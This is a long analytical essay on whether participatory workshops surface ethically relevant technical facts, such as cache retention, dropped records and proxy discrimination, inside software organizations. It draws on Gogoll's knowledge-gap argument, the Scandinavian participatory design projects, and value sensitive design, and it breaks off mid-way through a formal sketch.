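# Whether Participatory Workshops Surface Ethically Relevant Technical Knowledge Inside Organizations

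## The technical facts at stake and the workshops meant to bring them out

In a participatory workshop, people with different relationships to a product examine it or design it together. Engineers attend, and the group may also include managers, lawyers, designers, users, and people who never use the product but are affected by it. Organizations hold these workshops partly for ethical reasons. Small technical facts sometimes determine whether a system treats people well, and the people who know those facts are often not the ones who decide what to do about them. A workshop brings both groups together in the hope that the facts will come out and somebody will act on them.

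*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a cache, a temporary store of copies that lets a system answer quickly, keeps user data for 72 hours after the company has processed a deletion request. This can happen when cached copies expire on a timer and the deletion routine clears only the main database. The developer sees the timer as just a setting, and three days seemed a fair compromise because a shorter timer would mean more database queries and slower pages.

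The developer cannot tell from the code whether those 72 hours matter ethically, because much depends on what the company told its users. Google tells people that removing deleted data from its storage systems generally takes around two months, and that encrypted backups can hold data for up to six months. Three days in a cache would be consistent with a notice like that, but would contradict a promise to erase everything at once. In a more extreme case, the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in 2021 that Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts but had kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the files, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads.

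The developer would need to know about more than the notice. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, says on its *Right to erasure* page that organizations must be "absolutely clear" with people about what will happen to their data, including in backups. An organization that cannot overwrite a backup immediately must put the data "beyond use", which means holding the copy for no other purpose until the scheduled overwrite. The regulator thinks the leftover copy may then be unlikely to pose a significant risk, depending on the context. This guidance covers backups, and a cache is harder to put beyond use because its purpose is to serve data. The developer would therefore need to know whether a support agent's screen or a recommendation feature still reads from the cache during the three days, and another engineer may be the only person who knows. The users' circumstances matter too, because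 a three-day delay is much more serious for the address of someone hiding from a violent partner than for a deleted playlist.

Sometimes the second fact is unsettled. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 European data protection authorities questioned organizations that handle personal data, and 764 replied. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about deletion from backups. Some organizations deleted a person's data there only when the next backup overwrote it. One authority found it hard to decide whether organizations that delete in increments over long periods meet the legal duty to erase "without undue delay". The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, now suggests guidance on what the phrase means for backups. If a developer asked the legal department whether 72 hours is too long, the correct answer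 might be that it depends.

### Implementation knowledge and context knowledge

The cache example involves two kinds of knowledge. Implementation knowledge is what the people who build a system know about how it behaves, including its edge cases, defaults and silent failures. Context knowledge is what others know about who uses the system, under what conditions, how those users are vulnerable and which rules apply. Making the ethical judgment requires knowing about both the timer, which is implementation knowledge, and the privacy notice, which is context knowledge.

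In another example with the same structure, Gogoll describes a function that checks incoming records and drops malformed ones without flagging them. This is harmless for a log of page views but may not be for medical records. Something close to this happened in England in the autumn of 2020, when files holding 15,861 positive COVID-19 results failed to load from the laboratory system into the contact-tracing system. The patients got their results as usual, but contact tracing ran about three days late, which put at risk the people whom the patients' contacts went on to meet.

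Even with all of this known, the size of the harm was hard to judge. An early modelling study suggested 30 to 40 percent more deaths. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in...*, later followed the actual cases. They found more infections among people outside the household at the second step of the chain, 7.9 percent against 5.9 percent in an unaffected comparison group. They found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, though deaths were so rare that the study could have missed a small effect. An engineer who spots a dropped record can report that it is missing, but epidemiologists have to work out how much its absence matters, and they did not give this answer until 2023.

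Rounding is a subtler case. A payment system may contain fallback logic that rounds in the company's favour in rare situations, by pennies each time but by more across many transactions. Timekeeping software shows how a rule can look fair in the code and still cost people money. In *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance*, Tippett, Alexander and Eigen (2017) examined thirteen common programs and described features that let employers cut paid hours by default. One feature rounds clock-in times to the nearest quarter of an hour. According to The Conversation's *How timekeeping software helps companies nickel and dime their workers*, a worker who logs in at 8:56 loses four minutes and one who logs in at 9:04 gains four. But if the employer punishes lateness, workers tend to log in a little early, and they lose more minutes than they gain. The programmer knows the rounding rule and a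 personnel manager knows the attendance policy, but neither has a reason to ask the other.

The roles overlap. Gogoll grants that a senior engineer with years in one domain learns a good deal about its customers and regulations, and may see the connection unaided. But this ability does not carry over to an unfamiliar product, and the organization loses it when the engineer leaves.

Some implementation knowledge is also tacit, meaning that its holder shows it in practice but cannot easily put it into words. A developer may work around a function every week without ever having said that it loses records. This is one reason organizations hold meetings instead of sending round a form. Gogoll cites a study of 46 small and medium-sized software companies in which people acquired and shared tacit knowledge mainly through good social interaction and less through formal mechanisms. A form asking developers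 to report anything with ethical implications also works only if they can already tell which details have them.

### The formats

Four formats recur in the research, and their names overlap in use.

Participatory design is a tradition, begun with Scandinavian trade unions, in which the people a system will affect help design it. In a participatory design workshop, future users such as nurses or machine operators work alongside designers or researchers, who also run the session. The group typically produces sketches, mock-ups or an agreed account of how the work should go. Users bring plenty of context knowledge, but implementation knowledge enters only if the system already exists and someone who builds it attends.

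A co-design session is a meeting in which people from different roles make or revise something together, such as a prototype, a checklist or a plan. A designer or researcher usually leads it. Many writers use "co-design" and "participatory design" interchangeably. Others reserve "participatory design" for processes that include everyone with a stake in the matter, but still count as co-design a session inside one company where engineers, product managers and lawyers work on a draft checklist. What the group makes is useful to anyone studying the session afterwards, because a new line in a checklist stays on record, unlike a spoken remark.

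Value sensitive design is a method that may include workshops. Its practitioners, usually design researchers, carry out three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, they identify the stakeholders, including people who never use the system, and the values at stake. In the empirical part, which is where workshops are used, they question and observe those people. In the technical part, they examine how features of the system support or hinder the values. The result is a set of design requirements. For privacy, a team might require that a deletion request clear every copy within a day, and an engineer trying to meet that requirement would then encounter the copies held in the cache.

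An ethics workshop is a facilitated session in which a team examines the ethical side of its own project. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes Moral Imagination, a Google programme that ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. Teams volunteer, usually because a team lead, a product manager or another member asks for a workshop. The facilitators are chosen for knowing ethics and enough engineering to discuss the project in the team's own terms. They first meet the person who asked, then use that conversation to write a scenario that places the team's technology in a future where its ethical consequences are clear.

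The workshop takes one or two days. Participants take the roles of users, affected communities, regulators or hostile actors and describe how the technology looks from each position. They then discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the project touches, what they are responsible for and what they are unsure about. At the end they write "Responsibility Objectives", which are commitments to particular investigations, design changes or reviews. These go into the team's ordinary planning documents.

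Most participants in this workshop are engineers, so they know a lot about the implementation, but users are represented only by engineers playing them. If nobody in the room has read the privacy notice, the colleague playing the regulator will have to guess what it says. The scenario is based on what the facilitators learned at the first meeting, so it will probably leave out a setting that only one developer knows about. That setting will come up only if the developer mentions it.

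### Three questions

Suppose a company holds such a workshop and the developer who set the 72-hour timer attends. A researcher would need separate evidence for whether anyone mentioned the timer, whether anyone saw that it mattered ethically, and whether the people making the decision believed the person who said so.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. The developer may mention the timer while explaining why the pages load quickly, and the others may nod and move on without seeing what it means. Or the developer may have recognized the problem months ago and kept quiet. The developer may also mention the timer as a technical detail, and the lawyer who drafted the notice may be the one who recognizes the problem. Finally, the developer may say plainly that the company is breaking its promise to its users, and a product manager may reply that privacy is a matter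 for the legal department and leave the timer unchanged.

Belief here means that the decision makers treat the claim as a reason, rather than just listening politely. This literature calls this uptake. They may still decide against the claim. For example, a manager who checks the notice, finds that it allows for 30 days and keeps the timer has taken the developer's point seriously.

Gogoll illustrates the difference between these steps with invented numbers. In his example, a decision involves ten ethically relevant links between a technical fact and a fact about use. For six of them, at least one person in the organization has access to both facts. People recognize the ethical point in three, and one shapes the decision. He calls the other nine the ethical knowledge gap. A workshop could get people to speak so freely that somebody had access to both facts in all ten links. If participants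 still recognized three and acted on one, the decision would be the same, even though a count of the facts on the whiteboard would show a large improvement.

### What good evidence would contain

The most useful study would follow particular facts through all three questions. It would need a record of which facts came up and an independent list of those that could have. Without that list, a transcript is hard to interpret, because a lively discussion may have covered most of what the engineers knew or very little of it. In an experiment, researchers can hand out the facts themselves, so they already have the list. In a real company, they would have to interview the engineers individually beforehand.

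The study would also have to establish whether the facts were new to the decision makers. A product manager who already knew about the cache may gain from discussing it, but the workshop did not surface it. Once a fact seems obvious, people are poor judges of whether they already knew it, so the study would need to ask them before the workshop.

The third question is what changed after the workshop, such as a shorter timer, a corrected notice, or a cancelled feature. Evaluators also need to record the reasons, because a team may have carefully decided to leave a system alone, or may have changed it because of a regulator's letter that arrived the same week. Comparison with similar teams that held no workshop, or that went through an ordinary design review, would help show whether the workshop made a difference. Satisfaction surveys are cheap and common, but they provide no direct evidence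 on any of the three questions.

The Google programme shows how far practice can fall short of this. Lange and colleagues drew on agendas, worksheets, drafts of objectives and the facilitators' debriefs, which suit their own question of why engineers take some ethics workshops seriously and dismiss others. They state that they have no formal outcome measures, and that the facilitators checked where possible whether teams had carried out their objectives but did not collect the answers systematically. They add that the teams had volunteered and were probably more receptive than most. This matters a lot for the developer with the cache, because a team that asks for an ethics workshop may be one where such a fact would have come out anyway.

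## The participatory design tradition and its case for workshops

The idea that workshops bring out knowledge that forms and interviews miss owes a great deal to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s. Trade unions there worked with computer researchers to give workers some control over the systems that employers were installing. Researchers made the argument about knowledge later, after they tried and failed to design tools for skilled workers based on what the workers told them.

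### The metalworkers and the typographers

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research, in a collaboration pioneered by the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Ehn, who worked on two later union projects, reports in his history *Scandinavian Design* that the first plan copied the studies managers commission. Two researchers and two union officials would examine some computer-based planning systems and write up demands, and local branches at four workplaces would comment. The union people found they could not use the results in the factories. The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the branches chose problems from their own workplaces and the researchers helped. Groups of members met for two or three hours at least twice a week and did homework in between.

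*Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) reports that the project uncovered an ethically relevant fact at one factory, which was that the design of a new production planning system would inevitably cause more overtime. The system's shop-floor terminals also took data from workers but gave them no information back. The workers learned this because they had time, technical help and a reason to examine the system, not because a developer spoke up in a meeting. The project also led to a local agreement with employers in 1974 and a national one in April 1975. The national agreement required management to inform shop stewards before putting decisions into effect, in language non-specialists could follow, and to give them access to the software and hardware documentation.

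UTOPIA, a more ambitious project, began in 1981. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from Sweden and Denmark set out to design new computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues report in *Co-operative Design* that five of the participants were union members. The researchers began in the usual way, with interviews, and used them to diagram how information moved through the work. In *Setting the Stage for Design as Action*, Ehn (1992) describes this approach as "not very successful".

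Ehn's explanation became the tradition's main argument. The typographers could name their tools and describe the order in which they used them: pick up the body text with the knife, place it at the bottom of its area, adjust it, then get the headline. But they could explain how to handle the knife, or what makes a page look balanced, only by doing it or by pointing to good and bad pages. Ehn borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds cannot put the sound into words. Interviews collect the first kind of knowledge, so a designer who builds from them will leave out much of what makes the work good, and neither side will notice because the description looks complete.

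The group's remedy was to set up a laboratory where people could handle a mock-up, with wooden mice, paper menus and sequences of colour slides that stood in for a changing screen. A typographer would sit at the mock-up and make up a page. As he worked, he could tell the designers that the screen had to fit a full page spread, show what he meant by cropping a picture, and notice when one version of the design let him get a balanced page and another did not.

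The best-known prop was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. The box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could work out what a cheap modern version would do for their jobs. In Ehn's view, all such props work this way, and they need not depict the future system accurately as long as they bring past experience to mind.

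The designers also taught the typographers. They could have told them that a screen above a certain size and resolution was very expensive, but in the laboratory they could also build that limit into the mock-up and let the typographers encounter it while using it. The two groups did not need to understand the exercise in the same way, as long as it made sense to each.

This evidence for workshops has weaknesses. The accounts come from the researchers who ran the project, and nobody recorded what the typographers knew beforehand, so it is unclear how much stayed hidden. When the group started using mock-ups, it also began visiting plants and trade shows together, and both sides spent far more time learning each other's trade. Either of these other changes might account for much of the improvement. A company that uses mock-ups without the months of acquaintance is trying something the project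 did not test. Ehn himself doubts that ordinary businesses offer the conditions for such a process. He also admits that most users in the union projects found design work boring, sometimes to the point of dropping out. The researchers later added role play and organizational games partly for this reason.

### ETHICS and participation inside the firm

Enid Mumford, of Manchester Business School, developed ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems), a method for involving staff without depending on a union. Its ethical principle is that people should have a say in how their own jobs change. It has no special procedure for spotting harm to customers or outsiders.

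Staff from the department that will use a new system form a design group. They identify problems with efficiency and job satisfaction in the present work and set technical and social objectives separately. They then look for a combination of technology and work organization that meets both sets of objectives. Systems analysts advise the group, and a steering committee of managers sets the limits. The group also lists the "variances", the points at which the work tends to depart from what it should be. This step bears on hidden knowledge because clerks know the variances well but seldom write them down. An organization could ask software developers for a similar list, since they know where a program tends to fail.

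ETHICS belongs to the sociotechnical school, which holds that an organization should design its technology and its work together. The Scandinavian researchers defined themselves against that school. Ehn writes that employers controlled most of the sociotechnical experiments in Sweden. They gave small groups more freedom on the shop floor but left the hierarchy above them unchanged, and the requirements for autonomy often disappeared in practice. Ehn still calls many of the school's tools extremely useful. His criticism is about Swedish factories and does not mention Mumford, but it is also relevant to any session that management convenes. A workshop in a present-day technology company resembles an ETHICS group much more than UTOPIA, because the employer picks the problem and decides what to do with the answer.

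### The law firm

Jeanette Blomberg, Lucy Suchman and Randall Trigg, researchers at Xerox in Palo Alto, spent part of the early 1990s in a large law firm, looking for uses for their company's document technology. Their paper *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (1994) contrasts work on the two sides of the firm.

On the corporate side, the researchers worked with an attorney who kept a cabinet of model contracts that he and his colleagues consulted. They scanned 862 of the documents, built a program to search them, and left it in his office for over two weeks with a video camera. A second attorney, trying out the search, criticized the words it used to sort documents into groups. Search programs normally ignore a fixed list of common words such as "and" and "the", but at this firm "corporation" and "agreement" were just as useless. When the researchers showed a video of his criticism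 to Xerox's product developers, one of them proposed giving each collection of documents its own list of words to ignore. The users' knowledge had changed the developers' plans, apparently in a single meeting.

On the litigation side, a large lawsuit could bring in hundreds of thousands of documents from the firm's client, some of which the firm had to hand over to the opponents. Junior attorneys sorted them. A litigation support office then recorded each document's type, date, names and contents in a database, which paralegals searched for the attorneys. A senior attorney told the researchers that for this recording "ideally, you hire chimpanzees to type in From, To. Date.", and that lawyers would do the thinking afterwards, when they read the documents.

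The researchers never saw the document coding during their time with the attorneys, and had to seek out the office where it was done. The supervisor was a former paralegal, and her staff were temporary workers, many with degrees. The researchers saw that the coding required constant judgment. A coder received a box of hundreds of loose pages and had to decide where one document ended and the next began. Paper clips were unreliable, so the coder had to understand each page well enough to tell whether it belonged with the pages around it. If the parties wrote an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, the coder had to guess which date an attorney would search for. An attorney who ran a search a year later would see only a date in a field, and could not tell that anyone had made a choice.

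The supervisor knew all this. She thought that her staff, who knew the documents well, could take over some of the coding by legal issue that the firm reserved for attorneys. She also thought that the attorneys got too little from the database because they did not know what it could do. Then the firm's Director of Technology telephoned the researchers to say that senior management was seriously considering closing the office and sending the documents to the Philippines for coding. He said the quality would be "guaranteed" but did not explain how. The supervisor did not know how far the plan had gone, and he asked the researchers not to tell her.

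The researchers kept the secret and arranged to present their findings to him. They first reviewed their account of the office with the supervisor so she could correct it. The Director and one litigation attorney heard the presentation, and the researchers could only hope that it had some influence. Meanwhile, the supervisor and her staff cut their costs by typing codes straight into the database and successfully disputed outsiders' claims that they could do accurate work much more cheaply. When the researchers wrote, the office seemed safe for the time being.

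In this case, the workers' knowledge was hidden and their standing was low, and each problem made the other worse. The attorneys thought the work required no thought, so they never looked at it and never learned otherwise. The people who could have corrected them were temporary staff and a supervisor from whom management was withholding information. The researchers were heard as outside experts from Xerox. The study cannot show whether the decision makers treated what they heard as a reason to act or simply responded to the lower costs. It also covers only one firm, described by people who had come to sympathize with the office. Still, it is hard to see how inviting a coder to a meeting with that senior attorney would have been enough.

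### When the builders hold the knowledge

In all these projects, the knowledge that workshops and prototypes brought out was mostly about the work, and it went from users to the people who build systems. In the case of the 72-hour cache, the developer knows the awkward fact, and a lawyer or a product manager needs to hear it. Because the knowledge has to go from the builder to others, only part of the Scandinavian argument applies.

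The claim that skill cannot be put into words is much weaker for something like a cache timer, which the developer could describe in one sentence. The developer does not mention it because nobody asks and it seems like an ordinary setting. The claim still holds for some of what builders know, such as an experienced engineer's sense that one part of the code will misbehave under load.

Ehn's explanation of why props work carries over better to software developers, though they would need different props. Following one real deletion request through the running system, with colleagues watching, might remind a developer of the cache, just as a cardboard box could remind typographers of the proof machine. A cardboard mock-up would not remind the developer, because it contains no cache. Diagrams of information flow failed with the typographers but might work well with developers, who draw such diagrams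 themselves. This is a reasonable guess from Ehn's theory, but the founding projects did not test it.

Mutual teaching is still possible in principle. UTOPIA's designers explained technical facts to non-specialists, the typographers, who understood them. But those facts were about the limits of a product that did not yet exist, and the designers had sided with the union from the start. A developer in a company workshop may have to explain that a product already on sale breaks a promise, in front of the manager who approved it.

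The law-firm finding applies here almost unchanged. Whoever chose 72 hours over 24 weighed faster pages against keeping deleted data for longer, much as a coder weighed three possible dates. An organization that regards this choice as configuration will not think to invite the person who made it to a workshop. Blomberg and colleagues learned what judgments the coders made by visiting them at their desks, which suggests that somebody should watch the builders at work before deciding whom to invite.

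### What became of the bargaining power

Besides mock-ups, the Scandinavian projects involved investigations led by unions, and people in the field have long complained that later practice left these out. At a railway repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, management was introducing a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Its project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed repair workers and broke their jobs into small steps. The computer then issued instructions, such as to fetch two tools, crawl into position and remove a cotter pin. After two years the local union was dissatisfied with its lack of influence, and in 1976 it turned to DEMOS, a research project run with Swedish unions. The union wanted the researchers only to check the timings. In discussion, the union and the researchers agreed that the threat to the workers' skill was more serious, and a union group of 14 began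 its own investigation.

Taking part in management's groups still achieved little. The talk there was technical, and according to Ehn, how the shop should plan its work never reached the agenda. Things changed when the union, backed by its central organization, demanded that ISA-KLAR stop until there was an agreement. Management accepted and set up new planning groups, in which repair workers did the design themselves. A technical specialist who checked their proposals made only minor adjustments. In the terms used earlier, the workers had spoken and understood what was at stake, and the union's power got them uptake.

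Beck (1996), in *P for Political?*, observed that young Scandinavian researchers were refining participation as a technique and showing little interest in politics. She reports Nygaard's remark that participatory design had originally been "merely a technique", secondary to democracy at work. The reasons colleagues gave her for the change included that it was no longer obvious whom to side with, that unions were busy saving jobs, and that companies now bought software from multinationals instead of commissioning it. Beck (2002), in *P for Political*, went further and argued that work that neither challenges patterns of dominance nor tries to understand how to is a problem for the field. The founders partly concede the point. Bødker and colleagues wrote of themselves, "We have become more of designers than of politicians". Bødker and Kyng later concluded that the techniques had survived but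 the field had largely forgotten the alliance with strong partners, and that workers may lose interest in participating once conflict looms.

Others disagreed. Dittrich (2003), in *We are not yet there!*, replied that methods are themselves political, because people who have helped to design software stop treating it as something they must put up with. When her research team asked the head of a public service office if they could talk to the system's designers, the head answered, "The designers? That's us!" She added that the democratic promise goes unfulfilled without methods usable outside universities. Kanstrup (2003), in *D for Democracy*, held that current research was still inherently political. Kyng (2010), in *Bridging the Gap Between Politics and Techniques*, sought a middle way and urged researchers to attend to issues such as project funding, the role of companies and intellectual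 property.

Bødker and colleagues also record an irony that is awkward for the critics. In the early 1980s Swedish unions were stronger than ever, yet production in the workplaces hardly changed. By 2000 the unions were weaker, but production had moved in the direction the workers had once proposed, with strong support from top management. Managers had come to believe that skilled and involved workers were good for business. Dittrich's optimism about methods looks most plausible in cases like this, where the employer gains from what the workers know. It is less convincing for a fact that costs the employer money, such as the need to clear a cache sooner even though pages will load more slowly. Örebro is the better guide to that kind of fact, though a 1988 report on the shop attributed the longer-term changes there only partly to the collective agreement, and partly to a new managing director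 whose ideas about efficient work largely matched the union's.

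## The argument that bringing people together is not enough

The repair workers at Örebro understood the threat to their skill but could do little about it until their union forced the issue. Jan Gogoll's doubts about workshops would apply even in a company where nobody lacked power or goodwill. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, the April 2026 preprint that describes the 72-hour cache, he asks why ethical software development is still so difficult after two decades of professional codes, ethical frameworks and participatory methods. He argues that companies divide up knowledge in a way that keeps it from the people who need it, so those who make a decision often cannot judge it ethically, even when their colleagues collectively know everything relevant.

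Gogoll blames three mechanisms. Dispersal is the spread of the relevant facts across roles, so no one person knows them all. An interpretive deficit exists when somebody knows a fact but lacks the categories to see that it matters ethically. Credibility attenuation is the weakening of a claim as it passes from the speaker's recognized field into a field that belongs to another role. Bringing people together addresses only dispersal. He therefore calls participation necessary but insufficient. Without it the facts stay scattered, but participants who hear them all may still miss their ethical significance, and a participant who sees it may fail to convince anyone.

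Gogoll collected no new data and used hypothetical examples, so he can explain why a workshop might fail but not how often workshops do.

Gogoll was more hopeful in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), where he and his colleagues argued that codes of conduct cannot ensure ethical software and that ethical deliberation should move into the development process. They wanted companies to train engineers in ethics and let development teams deliberate, with an ethicist to guide them if necessary. Gogoll still wants deliberation, but he now thinks that training individuals achieves little if the organization keeps classifying their decisions as purely technical.

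### No price for an ethical fact

The idea of dispersed knowledge comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how an economy can use knowledge that no single mind possesses. He was thinking mainly of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty, rather than of science. This knowledge cannot reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, and that they can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up and users everywhere economize without needing to know which of the two happened.

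A developer's knowledge of a cache timer is local in the same way. But a company has no internal market prices. Budgets, performance targets and internal charges are rough substitutes for judging efficiency, since a team that wastes server time will overspend and somebody will eventually ask why. Gogoll argues that no substitute for prices conveys ethical facts. A cache that breaks a privacy promise does not show up as a cost until the harm has happened outside the company.

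This claim is a little too strong. Companies do count privacy complaints and overdue deletion requests, and a privacy team could make deletion speed a performance target, and then a 72-hour delay would register. Still, somebody would first have to see that speed matters and know that there are extra copies whose deletion needs to be timed.

An ethical fact also differs from the price of tin in a deeper way. A buyer can respond sensibly to a higher price without knowing the reason for it. A developer who learned only that the cache had become an ethical problem would need to know why before deciding whether to shorten the timer, block the support agents' access or ask the lawyers to rewrite the notice. If that is right, it counts in favour of meetings, because people can explain reasons to each other in a meeting but not through a performance target.

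Companies usually try to collect dispersed facts through code reviews, architecture documents, risk assessments and compliance checklists. Besides pointing out that some of the knowledge is tacit, Gogoll objects that the number of details is enormous and that an instruction to "report anything with ethical implications" presupposes that developers can already recognize those implications. To decide which of a few hundred settings matter ethically, a developer would have to know what the company has promised, who uses the product and which laws apply. This is the context knowledge that the reports were supposed to be combined with. Without it, a developer might report nothing despite following the instruction as well as possible, or report everything and give the lawyers a list too long to read.

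The circle is easier to break if the lawyer asks first. The lawyer who drafted the privacy notice does not know about the cache, but can ask which copies of a user's data survive a deletion request, and for how long. The developer can answer without any ethical insight. Gogoll recommends something like this, called targeted aggregation, in which the organization conducts structured local inquiry where it has already identified a risk. This will work for risks that somebody can anticipate in general terms. A lawyer would be much less likely to ask whether the import function silently discards malformed records.

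Research by Cataldo and colleagues, which Gogoll cites, found that coordination needs in software projects change quickly and often cross team boundaries. A workshop invitation list made a month earlier may well leave out an engineer whose work has since become relevant.

### Facts without categories

Hayek's remedy of letting the people on the spot decide would leave the decision about the timer to the developer. Gogoll, drawing on the organizational theorist Karl Weick, thinks this would fail even if the developer had all the facts. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as turning circumstances into a situation that people can put into words and use as a basis for action. In Weick's account, people look for a plausible interpretation that lets them carry on, rather than the most accurate one.

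Engineers are very good at this within their own field. They see the cache as a trade-off between storage cost and speed. That description is adequate for engineering, so nothing prompts them to look for another, and the ethical side never comes up. Gogoll gives another example, of a developer who adds detailed logging to make faults easier to trace. This is good practice, and the developer thinks of it as improving reliability, but the logs may also hold sensitive records of what users did, which somebody could later use for another purpose.

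A senior engineer who knows that vulnerable people use the product, and knows exactly how the cache behaves, may still think of the cache as a performance matter. Gogoll suggests that years of practice can make this worse, because the engineer fits every new situation into familiar categories before considering another reading. He admits that this needs empirical investigation. If he is right, a workshop in which a product manager tells engineers who their users are would change little. He thinks engineers need a new vocabulary.

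How much this matters probably depends on the case. A developer who doesn't know that the company has promised immediate erasure lacks only that fact. Once told, the developer can see the problem with the cache, because everyone understands what a broken promise is. Other cases require more specialized ideas, such as indirect discrimination.

Gogoll makes a related distinction between techno-generic and domain-specific values. Techno-generic values arise from the kind of technology, as fairness does with machine learning. Engineers can learn about these in their training, and companies can build them into tools such as bias audits, so he regards the interpretive deficit as the main obstacle here and a manageable one. Domain-specific values depend on what the system is used for. A classification error matters far more in a system that allocates medical treatment than in one that recommends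 films, and a developer may not be able to tell from the code which use the system is for. For these values he considers dispersal the main obstacle. By his account, then, a workshop that simply puts a nurse and a developer in the same room should do some good in medical software. He expects the worst difficulty where both kinds of value are involved.

There is some independent evidence that people can work with a fact but have no way of talking about its ethical side. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. One took part in investigations that looked for patterns in visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. When the researchers asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the interviewee answered, "I don't know how much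 more to add to that, sorry". The researchers take this to mean that the interviewee had no established frame for the concern. That is a reasonable reading, though someone who preferred not to discuss profiling might have said the same.

### The insurance example

In Gogoll's longest example, a data team at an insurance company builds a pipeline that combines customers' purchase history, location and credit scores into risk profiles, which the company uses to set prices. One step, called geocoding, matches each customer's address to demographic data for the census block, which in a city may be a single block of houses. The racial and economic makeup of the neighbourhood therefore affects the risk score and the price, even though the pipeline never uses race as a variable.

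Each group in the company knows part of this. The data engineer knows that the geocoding step exists and that its output correlates strongly with race and income. The actuaries, who calculate the insurer's risks, know that the company uses the scores to price health and life insurance. The legal department knows that many jurisdictions prohibit using race in pricing, and that the law on stand-ins for race is unclear. The marketing team knows that the company advertises "AI-driven fairness", and management wants to avoid such stand-ins for ethical and reputational reasons. Together these facts suggest that the company may be practicing automated redlining, which means treating people worse because of the racial makeup of their neighborhood, while telling the public that its prices are fair.

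Suppose the company invites all of them to a workshop. The engineer sees the census data as added information that improves the predictions. It does improve them, and engineers judge such features by that standard. Gogoll thinks the engineer may even know in the abstract that geography correlates with race and still not connect this to redlining. An actuary who hears that geographic features predict costs well may be pleased, since predicting costs is an actuary's job. Everyone could leave better informed, with the geocoding step still in place. Even if the engineer does say that the census data amounts to putting race into the price, a manager may treat the objection as a request for another statistical analysis.

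The example is less discouraging than Gogoll makes it look. The engineer and one actuary together know enough to work out that prices follow race. The other facts make the practice possibly illegal and certainly hypocritical, but a small meeting could uncover much of the problem without them. The engineer doesn't know about stand-ins for race, but the company's lawyers do, so a lawyer who heard about the census data would have both the fact and the concept.

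Much would then depend on how the engineer described the step. A lawyer would probably not question "geographic features show high predictive value", but might well interrupt at "we look up each customer's neighbourhood in the census". A facilitator could draw out the second kind of description, without teaching engineers any ethics, by repeatedly asking them to say in ordinary words what the system does to one particular customer.

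### Value sensitive design from the bottom up

Of the participatory methods, Gogoll criticizes value sensitive design most specifically, objecting that it runs from the top down, from values through norms to specifications. But facts like the cache timer arise at the bottom, when somebody writes the code. No one derives a 72-hour timer from a value, so a team working down from the value of privacy may never come across it.

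Proponents of the method describe it differently. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel (2024) says in *Design for values* that a team can build the hierarchy from either end. Starting at the bottom, the team takes a requirement and asks what the designers want it for, and so reconstructs values that nobody had stated. The Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, a short guide to the method, says a team can begin with a value, a technology or a context of use.

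The founders' own first example also mixes the directions. Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* describes a project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. Friedman and her collaborators began with a value, informed consent, and broke it down into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They used these to examine how two existing browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had changed since 1995. The controls had improved, but in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user.

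The researchers then redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each cookie as a website set it. While evaluating the new design, they recognized that people who face too many requests for consent stop paying attention to them, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their definition of the value.

So Gogoll's criticism is unfair to the method as its founders describe it, although it may be fair to much of the practice. His worry about hidden facts still holds, because outsiders cannot see the cache, whereas anyone who installed the browser could find out what it did with cookies by default.

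Van de Poel's bottom-up question does not help much with the cache either. If a team asks for the sake of what the system keeps data for 72 hours, the answer is that this saves database queries, which serves the value of speed. The question gives the team no reason to think of privacy, which the setting harms. Van de Poel's prototyping and testing stage looks more useful, because there the team checks whether the design respects the intended values and looks for unintended consequences. A tester could file a deletion request and then search the running system for the supposedly deleted data. That might uncover the cache without any developer having to mention it.

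### The gap in symbols

Gogoll also sketches his argument formally. The sketch makes some of his claims precise enough to check, though he does not intend it as a working model.

Take a decision *d*, such as how long a cache should keep its data. *I(d)* is the set of implementation facts relevant to it, and *X(d)* is the set of relevant context facts. The ethically relevant relations, *R(d)*, are pairs with one fact of each kind:

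*R(d)* ⊆ *I(d)* × *X(d)*

One such pair is the 72-hour timer and the promise of immediate erasure. Another is the timer and a user in hiding. A pair may also represent a missed opportunity. Gogoll imagines a developer who understands a notification system in detail but knows nothing about the patients who use it, and so cannot see how it might support their recovery.

A relation is visible, and belongs to *V(d)*, if at least one person in the organization has access to both of its facts. Recognition is a further step. *L_a(d)* is the set of relations that person *a* actually recognizes among those visible to *a*, and *L(d)* can stand for all the relations that anybody recognizes. Gogoll measures a person's interpretive deficit as the share of visible relations that the person misses:

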